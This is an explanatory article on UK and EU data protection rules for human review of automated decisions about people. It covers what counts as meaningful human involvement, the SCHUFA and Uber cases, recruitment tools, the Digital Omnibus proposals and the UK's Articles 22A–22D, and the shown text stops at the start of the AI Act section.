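# Human review of AI-assisted decisions: explaining the human judgement, and how people can ask for review or object

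## What is human review of an AI-assisted decision?

Human review of an AI-assisted decision means that a person checks what an automated system has concluded about someone, or the decision that followed. An AI-assisted decision is any decision about a person in which an organisation uses an AI system's score, recommendation or classification, whether or not a human also takes part. Banks use such systems for loans, employers for sifting job applications, public bodies for benefits and insurers for medical cover. The review can happen before the decision takes effect, or afterwards because the person affected asked for it. Data protection law in the UK and the EU treats these two cases quite differently.

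### Three arrangements

For some years, Uber's system suspended drivers' accounts with no human involved in the decision when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated a driver too low. If the low ratings persisted, it closed the account permanently. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out. Complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022 led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber €824,990,000, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national regulators sit. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

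Perhaps more often, a system gives a recommendation and a person decides. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guidance chapter on automated decision-making (ADM). A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The stakes can be much higher. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

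In the remaining arrangement, review on request, the system's decision takes effect and a person looks at it only if someone complains. The ICO describes a bank whose software profiles customers' spending and repayments and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. Nobody at the bank reviews the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO still counts this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. The possibility of a later review does not change how the bank made the decision.

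### A loan refused

Suppose someone applies for a loan of £8,000. The lender's system scores the application at 540, below the cut-off of 580. Part of that 40-point gap comes from a missed payment that appears on the applicant's record by mistake.

In version A the system refuses the loan, and no member of staff sees the application. In version B a loan officer sees the score of 540 and refuses the loan.

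The applicant gets the same answer either way, based on the same mistake. No one could spot the mistake from the score alone. Correcting the record would presumably raise the score, but perhaps not to 580, so the applicant might not get a loan even if a review finds the error.

### What the legal terms mean

The lender here is the *controller*, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and so answers for the decision.

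Two further definitions come from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which rewrote this part of the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A decision is *solely automated* if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It is a *significant decision* if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. The ICO considers that refusing a visa or a benefit has a legal effect. Automatically rejecting an online credit application has a similarly significant effect, and automated hiring can too. A video service's recommendations usually have neither. Context also matters, since a decision that barely affects most people may seriously affect a child or someone short of money. The ICO therefore tells organisations to apply the safeguards to every decision of a given type unless they can reliably identify the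 people whom it will seriously affect.

A prior question is whether the system has made a decision at all. A shop that programs its till to accept certain payment cards has made the decision itself, and the till only carries it out. The lender's cut-off looks different, even though a human chose 580, because the 540 comes from an evaluation of one person's history. The ICO's closest example is a lettings platform that analyses a would-be tenant's payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords, then allows or blocks the lease. The ICO treats that outcome as a decision because it depends on a judgement about the person. On the same reasoning, version A is a significant, solely automated decision.

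### Human involvement and human intervention

The ICO warns organisations not to confuse *human involvement* with *human intervention*. In its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), human involvement is the part people play while the organisation is making the decision, and it must happen in every case before the decision takes effect. Human intervention is a review of a solely automated significant decision after the organisation has made it, when the person affected asks for one. A manager who spot-checks one refusal in fifty provides neither, because most applicants get no check before the decision and none asked for the check that did take place.

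The UK safeguards apply only to significant decisions that are solely automated. For those decisions, the controller must give the person affected information about the decision, let them make representations (put forward their own views, corrections and evidence), provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome. If someone was meaningfully involved before the decision was made, it is not solely automated and these particular duties do not apply.

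The applicant in version A can insist that a human look at the refusal, but the applicant in version B may not be able to, at least under these articles, because a human already has. That is fair if the loan officer really considered the application. If the officer merely passed on what the screen showed, the involvement was not meaningful, so version B is legally the same as version A and the lender owes the applicant a review. The applicant's right to a review therefore depends largely on what the officer did in the few minutes or seconds before refusing, which the applicant could not see.

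The lender also has a reason to overstate its officer's role, because a larger role would free it from some obligations. The extent of human involvement is also at issue in recruitment. The ICO found that many employers who automate part of their hiring are probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

These examples come from *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which the ICO published as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

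The officer who passes on the screen's answer may be acting in good faith. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when other information shows that it is wrong. In version B, an officer showing this bias would refuse because the score is 540, even though the file includes a bank statement showing that the payment arrived on time. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. People can also err in the other direction, by habitually rejecting the system's suggestions on principle. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from CNIL, the French data protection authority, warns that either tendency can lead to worse decisions than the system would have made alone.

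### Where the rule came from

The rule on automated decisions predates most of the technology it now governs. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to link the data it held on citizens through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The scandal led to France's data protection law of 1978. Djeffal (2020) traces how the law came to include a rule on automated decisions in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. The government's draft barred fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private organisations. Legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. They accepted that human decisions could be wrong too, but they feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

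The final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) was stricter about court decisions than about administrative or private ones, a distinction that later laws dropped. Administrative and private decisions that judged someone's behaviour could not rest *solely* on an automated profile of that person, while court decisions of the same kind could not rest on such a profile at all. In other words, the legislators did not think that giving a judge the last word was enough protection. The next article gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

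Few countries followed, and the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, did not cover the subject. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule to the rest of the EU by requiring member states to grant a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or significant effects and evaluated things like a person's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work.

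Bygrave (2000) pointed out in *Minding the machine* that, read strictly, the word "solely" would cover no automated decisions, since humans write every program. Bygrave proposed that a decision should still count as solely automated if it goes out in a person's name but nobody actively assessed the result first. The UK's present wording about meaningful involvement is recognisably the same idea.

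The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the rule. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a stricter version. Under that version, profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour) that led to legal or significant effects could not be "solely or predominantly" automated, and it had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment. Version B might well have fallen within this wording, because the officer had little to go on but a score, and the lender would then have had to explain what the officer concluded. Djeffal describes the final article as a compromise that substantially changed the content. Article 22 contains neither the word "predominantly" nor that duty to explain.

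The UK kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The new articles permit most significant decisions made solely by automated means if the safeguards are in place, whereas the EU's Article 22 restricts such decisions, with listed exceptions.

### Why people want a human there

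The most practical reason for human review is that systems make mistakes. Errors such as out-of-date data can spread quickly through an automated process and affect many people, according to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026). A profile that is accurate for a group can also be wrong about one of its members. The false missed payment is a data error, and a person who checked the information behind the score might catch it.

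Another reason is to give the person affected a hearing. When the European Commission proposed the forerunner of Article 15 in 1990, it said it wanted to protect people's interest in "participating in the making of decisions" that matter to them. It worried about institutions judging someone on a "data shadow" alone. The updated Convention 108 makes a hearing part of the right itself, protecting people from solely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". In the loan case, hearing the applicant is nearly the same as catching the error, because the lender's records show the payment as missed and the applicant is the person most likely to know otherwise. But the applicant can only say so after learning that the payment counted against them.

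Bygrave adds that being judged by a machine can sometimes insult a person's dignity, even if the score is perfect.

People also want someone to answer for the outcome. This wish appears in sources from the French report of the 1970s to the Uber case, where the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the deactivations first, as reported in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). In 1992 the Commission warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. This concern applies to version B, where a person is present but defers to the computer. The rule that the Commission was defending covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether it covers version B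 depends on how much the person must do before the decision no longer counts as solely automated.

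## When does a person's involvement count as meaningful?

The GDPR does not define human involvement. The UK's new articles add the word "meaningful" but set no minimum for what a person has to do, although ministers can add detail by regulation. For now, the tests in use come from regulators' guidance and a handful of cases in which someone questioned a company's claim that people had made the decision.

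### The European guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB, set out the main European test in its 2017 guidelines, revised in early 2018. The guidelines no longer bind anyone in the UK, but the ICO thinks they may still help on some points.

Under these guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

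An organisation can meet some but not all of these conditions. A loan officer may read the whole file but have no power to override the score. A branch manager may have that power but not know what a score of 540 measures, and so be unable to tell whether a reason for overriding it is good. Someone with both the power and the knowledge may never open the file. The Working Party also wanted controllers, when assessing a system's risks, to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

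### The ICO's five criteria

The UK regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 has a longer list. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026 for the final version, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is keeping the previous version available until the final one is published. It also plans to draw on the new guidance for a statutory code of practice, so the draft's wording matters more than that of most drafts.

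The ICO first says that the person must assess the decision before the organisation applies it to anyone. If a lender refuses people automatically and staff check the refusals the next morning, they may correct some mistakes, but their review comes too late to count as meaningful involvement.

The person must also be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The ICO lists these as two criteria without explaining how they differ. Presumably influence depends on how the process works, while discretion and authority depend on what the organisation permits. If the lender's software sends out the refusal whatever the officer types in the comments box, the officer has no influence. The officer has no discretion if the software has an "approve" button but head office forbids anyone to press it for scores below 580.

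The ICO expects reviewers to be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A loan officer, for instance, would need to know that the system cannot distinguish a real default from a payment marked as missed by clerical error.

The ICO's last criterion is that the person takes into account the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". This is narrower than the European wording, under which the reviewer should consider *all* the relevant data. Information that the system never had may be highly relevant, but the ICO's wording doesn't cover it because the decision was not based on it. The ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive, so the difference may be unintentional, but it could still determine the outcome of a case.

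It seems that a review must be able to change the outcome to count as meaningful, but the reviewer can still agree with the system. The ICO's draft says the person should review the decision in time "to ensure actual impact on the outcome". Read literally, this would exclude every reviewer who agrees with the system. Yet in the ICO's clocking-in example, the HR manager issues the warning that the data pointed to, and the ICO counts this as meaningful.

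A person should apply the criteria to every decision they make about someone, so the manager who checks one refusal in fifty does not meet them. The check is still worth doing because it may reveal a good deal about how well the system works, but it does not help the applicants whose refusals the manager never checks.

Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Whoever chose the lender's cut-off of 580 knew nothing about the applicant. If design did count, hardly any decision would be solely automated. Bygrave saw this problem in a strict reading of "solely".

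A clerk who enters an applicant's salary and address works on an individual case, and a typing error can affect the result. But the system still evaluates the application, and the ICO treats the outcome as solely automated if the clerk only enters the data.

The ICO adds that controllers must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because a complex profile is hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. It also tells controllers to record how the reviewer was involved.

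### Reviewers who cannot really disagree

A lender could meet all five criteria and still have reviewers who contribute nothing. In *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 blog post for the ICO, Binns and Gallo gave two reasons why a complex system meant to support human decisions could end up making them. These were automation bias and a lack of interpretability, meaning that the reviewer cannot work out what the output means or why the system produced it. The ICO later included both in its AI guidance, which predates the 2026 change in the law but covers them in more depth than the new draft.

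In the same guidance, the ICO says that a reviewer who has only the data the system had is arguably not taking any additional factors into account, so the decision may be solely automated. It suggests, among other remedies, having the reviewer speak to the person concerned. In recruitment, the system could count years of experience while a human judges how well the candidate writes.

A loan officer might spend half an hour on an application when the file contains only the credit record, which wrongly shows a missed payment. The officer studies the record, finds that the missed payment explains the low score, and refuses the loan. The officer has made an honest effort but cannot discover the error by rereading the record that contains it.

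It is unclear whether UK law requires extra information. The ICO hedges the point with "arguably" and "may", and the HR manager in the new draft seems to look only at the clocking-in data. That example is perhaps easier because a list of arrival times is simple to understand, and a manager probably has information about the employee that the system lacks, such as a recent hospital appointment. An officer who receives a credit score from a company they have never dealt with, about an applicant they have never met, has neither advantage.

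Interpretability is a matter of degree. The ICO suggests assessing it by whether the reviewer can predict how the output would change if the inputs were different, identify the inputs that mattered most, and notice when the output might be wrong. In the loan case, an officer who can predict such changes would know roughly what the score would have been without the missed payment. An officer who sees only "540" would have no way to estimate this.

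Software such as LIME can help reviewers understand a complicated model's output. LIME takes one output and fits a much simpler model to similar cases, to estimate which inputs led to the result. The ICO warns that the simple model does not represent the real system's logic and can mislead, especially when the real system uses very many variables. If reviewers can't make sense of the output and have no reliable tool for explaining it, they may start to agree with it without using any judgement, and the ICO regards the resulting decisions as effectively solely automated. A lender with good staff can therefore still fail the test for meaningful involvement if it chooses a model they can't interpret.

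Reviewers who nearly always agree with a system may still be assessing its outputs properly. If the system is right in 95 cases out of 100, a diligent reviewer will agree with it about 95 times, while one who clicks through without reading will agree 100 times. Over a week's work, the two may be hard to tell apart. (Real agreement rates are covered in a separate section below.) The ICO therefore says that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them.

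The ICO expects reviewers to give meaningful explanations for accepting an output as well as for rejecting one, which is unusual because most people only feel the need to justify disagreement. A note that the officer had checked the missed payment against the bank statement would be evidence of meaningful involvement, while "agreed with score" presumably would not. Because the GDPR makes controllers responsible for showing that they comply, a lender with no notes is in a weak position even if its officers were conscientious.

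### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) looked at the score instead of the reviewer. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have.

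OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

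In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself the decision where a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and the processing was plainly automated. As for whether the effects were significant, the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

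The court was also worried that people turned down because of an automated score could be left without an explanation of it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, because it would not have decided anything. The bank would generally be unable to explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU relied on a pattern across many applications and did not ask what anyone at the bank had done with OQ's. The ICO, by contrast, asks what happened in each one. On the CJEU's approach, a bank officer who studied one file with great care would not change the fact that the bank nearly always followed the score. Nor would it matter why the bank followed it, even if the scores were excellent, because the court was concerned with how much the bank's decisions depended on them.

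Refusal in almost all cases is enough to meet the "strongly" test, but the ruling sets no lower threshold. It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to other facts. In the loan case, the lender both calculates the score and makes the decision, so the gap that troubled the court does not arise in the same form. If an outside agency had supplied the score of 540, the case would be much more like OQ's, at least in the EU. UK courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020, though they may take them into account.

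### Uber and Ola in the Dutch courts

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Unlike SCHUFA, which had no reviewers to put forward, Uber said that employees on a specialist team had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that these employees had any real influence on the result, and that their part was little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court also treated the fraud probability scores that Ola's software assigned to drivers as automated decisions.

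The Uber ruling shows how the tests work when a company can point to actual people who were involved. Uber had to show what its team contributed, not just that the team existed and cases passed through it. Uber, rather than the drivers, had this information.

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced an €825 million fine. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority based its finding on the "complete absence of human intervention" in deactivating the accounts. The case is less useful for judging when involvement is meaningful, because the authority found no human involvement to assess.

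Uber disputes some of the facts. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives the most detailed account of its defence. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently close those accounts without a human review. It denies the finding that it automated permanent deactivations over low customer ratings. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

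The chance to dispute a suspension is human intervention after the decision, so it cannot make the original suspension less automated. The length of a suspension affects whether it was significant, although a driver who relies on the app for a living may find even a few days serious. The figure of 126 is relevant mainly to the size of the fine. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The fine also covers a separate failure to inform drivers properly, and the authority has not published how the total is split between the two.

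Uber's remaining argument is that people made the permanent decisions. If Uber can prove this, it would matter a great deal, and the courts would then have to examine what those people did, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023. They may do so in Uber's appeal.

### Hiring: a review for some candidates

The ICO has looked most closely at what human reviewers do in practice in the field of recruitment. Its report of 31 March 2026 drew on work with more than 30 employers (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*), and the conversations ran from March 2025 to January 2026 (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*). The report shows how the problem arises, but not how common it is, because the sample is not representative of British employers.

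Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions. The tools typically gave each candidate a "fit" score based on application forms or skills tests. The recruiter set how much weight the score gave to qualities such as adaptability. Hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked who went through to the next stage. The employers argued that a human was meaningfully involved because a manager made the choice.

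*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, however, found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates at all.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of their answers. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

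A single hiring process can therefore include both meaningful and token human involvement. A manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but a rejection gets only a click to confirm it. This is awkward because the candidates who get human attention are mostly those with no reason to complain.

Overall figures can hide this. Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool marks 40 green, 60 amber and 100 red. The manager reads all 40 green applications closely, invites 12 of those candidates to interview and turns down the other 28. The employer could truthfully report that its manager departed from the tool's recommendation 28 times, which sounds like independent judgement. But that close reading did nothing for the 100 candidates marked red. Someone would have to look at the red rejections separately to find out whether those candidates had a meaningful review.

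The ICO also gives an example of meaningful involvement, in which a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, has other material such as CVs to hand, and then decides whether each person progresses. This takes time, and employers buy these tools to save time, as the ICO acknowledges when it says they are designed to reduce human labour. It says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards. The second option is lawful in the UK and may well be the more honest one for an employer with thousands of applicants. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they already automated rejections entirely.

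### The loan officer again

In version B of the loan case, an officer refuses the applicant who scored 540. Under these tests, the officer's involvement may or may not count as meaningful. We assume that the file includes the bank statement showing that the "missed" payment arrived on time.

Suppose first that the officer spends 20 seconds on the application. The screen shows a name, the score and the words "below cut-off". The officer clicks "refuse" and moves on to the next one. At this pace, a hundred applications take just over half an hour.

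On paper, the lender meets several of the conditions. The officer clicks before the refusal is made, and a different click would have changed the result. Suppose the lender also allows its officers to approve loans below the cut-off and has trained this one well. The officer still has not assessed the application, because they have not looked at the data behind the score. The refusal is therefore solely automated under both the European guidelines and the ICO's criteria, and the lender owes the applicant the safeguards. Neither test sets a minimum time, and 20 seconds might be enough to review a short list of late arrivals, but it is too short to open and read this file.

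Now suppose the officer does open the file. The missed payment stands out as the main reason for the low score, so the officer checks it against the bank statement, sees it is a mistake, has the record corrected and runs the score again. The new score is 572, which is still too low, but the officer is allowed to go below 580 and considers approving the application. The applicant's rent already takes up more than half of their income, so the officer refuses and writes a few lines explaining why.

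The applicant is refused a loan in both cases, but the second refusal is the officer's own decision. The officer's involvement would have been just as meaningful if they had approved the loan. The lender can show the note to a regulator who asks.

Many real officers probably fall somewhere between the two. One might spend five minutes on the application, look up the credit record, see the missed payment and refuse without reading the bank statement. That officer has considered the data on which the score was based, and so might satisfy the ICO's draft wording. But the officer might not satisfy the European guidelines, which call for considering all the relevant data, because the bank statement was also in the file.

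## Which laws give a right to human review?

The refused loan applicant's rights depend a good deal on the country. In version A, where the refusal is fully automated, a British or French applicant can generally have a person review the decision. A Brazilian applicant can demand a review, but the lender may use another program to carry it out. California's new rules give applicants little help because they exclude most consumer lending. In version B, where a loan officer refuses the loan after seeing the score, applicants often have fewer rights because many of these laws stop applying once a person has been meaningfully involved. A few newer laws also cover decisions that a system only supported.

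### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so a company cannot use it to challenge an algorithm's decision to refuse it a loan. Individuals claim the right against the controller, even if the controller is based outside the EU, as long as it offers goods or services to people there. Since the SCHUFA ruling, the company that calculates a credit score can be held responsible, as well as the lender that relies on it.

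The article gives people a right "not to be subject" to significant decisions that are solely automated, with three exceptions. A controller may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. This is what people usually mean by the GDPR's right to human review, and it applies only within those two exceptions. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require these to include human intervention. A further paragraph allows the use of special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, only with the person's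 explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

An EU lender running version A would probably rely on the contract exception, because consent is a weak basis if refusing it means not getting a loan. The exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary" for the contract. The 2018 European guidelines read that word narrowly, so a controller cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of job applications may need a fully automated first sift. By that reasoning, a lender with 50,000 applications a day has a fair argument for using the exception, but a lender with 50 a day could ask its staff to read them.

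### A ban, or a right that someone has to invoke?

Lawyers have long disagreed about what "the right not to be subject to" such a decision means. It could be a ban that the controller must obey whether or not anyone complains. Or it could work like a right to object, so that the lender may automate an applicant's refusal unless that applicant objects.

The article's wording and position support the second reading. It uses the word "right", and it is in the GDPR's chapter on individuals' rights, next to other rights that people have to exercise for themselves.

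The exceptions fit a ban better than a right to object. If the rule protected only people who object, it would not need an exception for people who have explicitly consented. The safeguards would also make little sense. An applicant not covered by an exception could object and get a decision from a human, and one who was covered could ask for human intervention, so the exceptions would change very little.

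The 2018 guidelines treat the article as a ban, and in the SCHUFA judgment the Court of Justice called it a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke individually. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise describes current law as a general ban with listed exceptions. In practice, this reading prevails, at least in the EU. It matters most to people who never complain, because the lender has to find an exception before it switches the system on, and a regulator can act without waiting for an applicant to come forward.

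### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the package became two proposals. The AI Act proposal is now law, but the GDPR proposal is not, so Article 22 remains unchanged.

The Commission wanted two changes. The first, a change of form, would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take them only in the three listed cases. The second would make the contract exception apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The lender with 50 applications a day could then automate its refusals even though its staff have time to read every file. The Commission's explanatory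 recital adds that the controller should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, so a human decision would no longer be part of the comparison.

Critics objected to both changes. AK Europa said the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

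The criticism of the form seems overstated, because a rule that permits something only in three cases forbids it in all others, without anyone having to object first. The Commission's wording would arguably have settled the old dispute in favour of a ban, although people could no longer have relied on the language of a right in court. The contract change is the one with real consequences, because credit, insurance and many jobs involve a contract. EDRi's warning may prove correct as a prediction of how organisations would behave, but the proposal would still have required them to provide human intervention on request.

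The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved back towards the existing wording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A later compromise text dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which brings back the old ambiguity. But the Commission's point about contracts seems to have survived. Under the draft's recital, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it, so most of the practical relaxation remains.

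Three weeks later, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), a note from the Council's presidency, recorded no further change to the article or its recital. It listed seventeen ways the compromise would simplify the rules, none of which concerned automated decisions.

The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in document 14756/26. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The public argument was mostly about matters other than automated decisions. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) summarises the position on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but doesn't mention any change to the rules on automated decisions. The May and June wording on those rules therefore probably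 carried over into the October position, although the text went through further revisions in between.

Any change to Article 22 is some way off, because Parliament has not adopted a position and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. The draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed earlier that month, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the file, according to Rijo (2026), *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that the responsible commissioner, Michael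 McGrath, hopes Parliament will adopt a position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of Parliament, expects the talks there to run past the usual target of February.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has already made a larger change. Since 5 February 2026, a controller has not needed one of the three exceptions for most solely automated significant decisions. It needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, and must provide the four safeguards. These safeguards also apply when a law authorises the decision, whereas in the EU that law determines what the safeguards are.

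Stricter rules remain for special category data. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a significant decision based even partly on such data may be solely automated in only two situations. The first is when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based. The second is when there is a substantial public interest in using the special category data, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An insurer that automatically refuses cover because of someone's medical history would have to meet one of these conditions. The lender in version A does not have to, because it uses repayment records, which are not special category data.

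The Act also bars controllers from relying on "recognised legitimate interests" to make significant decisions solely by automated means. This new legal ground covers listed purposes, such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies, and does not require controllers to weigh their interests against the person's.

Ministers can adjust the system by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. They can add safeguards or rule that a particular measure is inadequate, but they cannot use this power to amend the list of four safeguards. A separate power lets them declare whether human involvement in a described type of case is meaningful. This second power may matter more. If ministers declared that a quick glance at a credit score was meaningful involvement, decisions made that way would no longer count as solely automated, and none of the four safeguards would apply, even though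 the list had not changed.

Separate rules apply to the police and the intelligence services. For the police, only decisions with adverse effects count as significant. A force may withhold the safeguards where it needs to, for example to protect an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect does not have to ask for this review and may never know it took place.

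The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. If the loan officer spends 20 seconds on an application and clicks "refuse", the decision would not count as entirely automated under this test, because the officer had that opportunity, whether or not they used it.

### Was the UK right to change the rule?

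The argument for the change is that the old exceptions were awkward to apply. A lender had to either decide, without a clear threshold, whether automation was "necessary" for a loan contract, or get consent that few borrowers could realistically refuse. Neither did much for the applicant. The new articles let the lender skip this step and concentrate on the safeguards, which do help applicants who use them. The old rule also gave organisations a reason to add a token human to the process. They have less reason to do this when they may lawfully automate, though some reason remains.

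The argument against the new rule is that it relies on people to protect themselves. Suppose a lender's system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them because of mistakes in their records, and one in twenty of those refused asks for a review. At best, the reviews will correct about five of the 100 mistakes. Under the old rule, unless an exception applied, a person would have had to consider all 1,000 applications before refusing them, and might have caught many more. EDRi's worry that automation will become the default applies more strongly to the UK, because the UK has dropped the need for an exception, while the Commission proposed only to widen one.

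How much applicants have lost depends on how often the old exceptions would have applied anyway. A large online lender could probably have relied on the contract exception before 2026, so its customers would have had to ask for a review then too. Applicants have lost more where no exception fitted, which was more likely for a small lender, or for a landlord using tenant-screening software that it did not really need. The change looks defensible where organisations take reviews seriously and tell people about them, but it serves people badly if they do not know that a system refused them or do not think to ask for a review. Ministers' power to decide what counts as meaningful human involvement makes the change riskier, because they could use it to remove the right to ask as well.

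### The EU AI Act

The AI Act does not give people a right to human review, although human oversight is one of its main requirements. This requirement applies to *high-risk* systems, including those that employers use to select candidates and lenders use to assess whether individuals are creditworthy.

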